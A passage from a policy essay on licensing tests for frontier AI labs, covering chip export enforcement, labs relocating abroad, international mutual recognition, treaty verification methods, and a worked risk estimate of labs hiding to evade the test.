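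The case became a scandal because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with her. He resigned on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the listing, after President Trump lobbied the directors. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had spent months on the case before Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the Justice Department then took it over. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, which may also explain the delay.

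Whatever the reason, the government took 17 months longer than Nvidia to act, even though the sales records existed. An entry-test authority would face similar pressure when a suspected evader was also a major customer of a powerful company. One remedy would be a law on entry tests that sets a deadline for deciding on every credible report of an undeclared project. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days.

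Megaspeed might not have needed to move any chips to help Chinese developers. Until the November rule, those developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and The Next Web reported that Megaspeed rented much of its equipment to Alibaba. Chip controls that apply only to the buyer don't cover anyone who rents the chips from the buyer, and the renter would be the applicant in an entry test.

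Specialists disagree about what the listing does. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that it would barely affect Megaspeed's purchases, because it lacks the footnote that would extend it to foreign-made goods and a Taiwanese company makes most Nvidia chips. The export office rejects this, and Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

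### Moving abroad

Data centres do move when a government restricts them. Singapore stopped approving new ones between 2019 and 2022, and the big cloud companies built in Malaysia instead, according to pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026). But Singapore's restriction applied to everyone, while a competence test would approve qualified labs, which would then have much less reason to leave.

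Moving the chips alone wouldn't help the sample lab, because Congress can regulate an American company wherever it rents its computers. The lab would have to move its 40 people and its headquarters. By the earlier estimates, staying would cost it less than $100 million in the first year, a small part of what it has raised. Most labs would put up with that to remain near their investors and future employees. A lab that expected to fail would be keener to go, so the few projects that left would tend to be the ones the test was for. (Founders might also leave to help a rival country get ahead, but they could do that now.)

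The United States could follow such a lab through its chips. The November rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and to chips installed before it came into force if their use changes. The US government could add a condition barring anyone from supplying a large training run by a lab without a recognised pass. That would work only while American chips were much better than the alternatives, and allies would resent it if they had no say in the exam.

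Countries could recognise each other's competence tests for AI labs, as they already do with certification in aviation. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if these meet common minimum standards. The United States also checks foreign aviation regulators. It downgraded Malaysia's in 2019, which stopped Malaysian airlines from adding American routes until 2022. To prevent a lab that failed in one country from passing an easier exam in another, countries would need to agree on a threshold and a minimum exam, share the names of labs that failed, and be able to suspend recognition of a lax examiner.

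The closest parallel in AI policy was President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that it let companies export advanced chips to 18 allies and partners without individual permission. Operators from the United States and certain partner countries could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and those partner countries. The rule recognised owners of computers but did not examine AI developers, and the US government alone wrote the list. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

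An arrangement among allies would leave out China, so some researchers have worked on treaties that don't require trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could identify suspicious sites from suppliers' records, satellite and infrared images, and news reports, and then visit them. Cameras could show whether anyone removed chips from a declared site. *How to Catch a GPU* adds that monitoring power use requires the electricity company's help, which a hostile government could refuse. A government could also generate its own power. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough for 100,000 H100s, which draw about 130 megawatts.

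These methods could probably verify a limit on very large training runs, but not whether a lab's staff were competent. No government is likely to let a rival's examiners interview its best researchers. A realistic treaty would have each country examine its own projects above a common threshold and let other countries check for undeclared sites. A country could still pass a favored domestic lab that was not competent.

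### Whether a leaky test is worth having

Critics of an entry test can argue that it would burden only the law-abiding. Careful labs would apply, pay for extra staff and wait, while careless ones trained in secret and got six months ahead. Hiding might also make a lab more dangerous, because the lab couldn't report an accident or ask outsiders for help.

Defenders reply that the largest projects, which probably carry most of the risk, are the hardest to hide. A company that hid its lab also couldn't publish, advertise its results or easily raise another billion dollars, and many researchers would refuse to do illegal work even if they were unlikely to get caught.

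A rough calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that without a test, ten labs are visible, each with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and three are hidden, each with a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 30%. Suppose also that the test halves the risk from every lab that takes it, and that going into hiding to avoid it doubles a lab's risk.

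| Visible labs that go into hiding | Total risk with the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 2 of 10 | 27% |
| 3 of 10 | 29% |
| 4 of 10 | 31% |

With these invented numbers, the test helps even though it never applies to the three hidden labs. It does harm only if at least four of the ten visible labs go into hiding, which seems unlikely for labs that need thousands of chips and outside money. Hiding is quite plausible for teams with 79 chips, which could do it easily. If the law covered those teams too, the critics would mostly be right about that part of the law, since the teams that came forward would be the ones already willing to follow rules.
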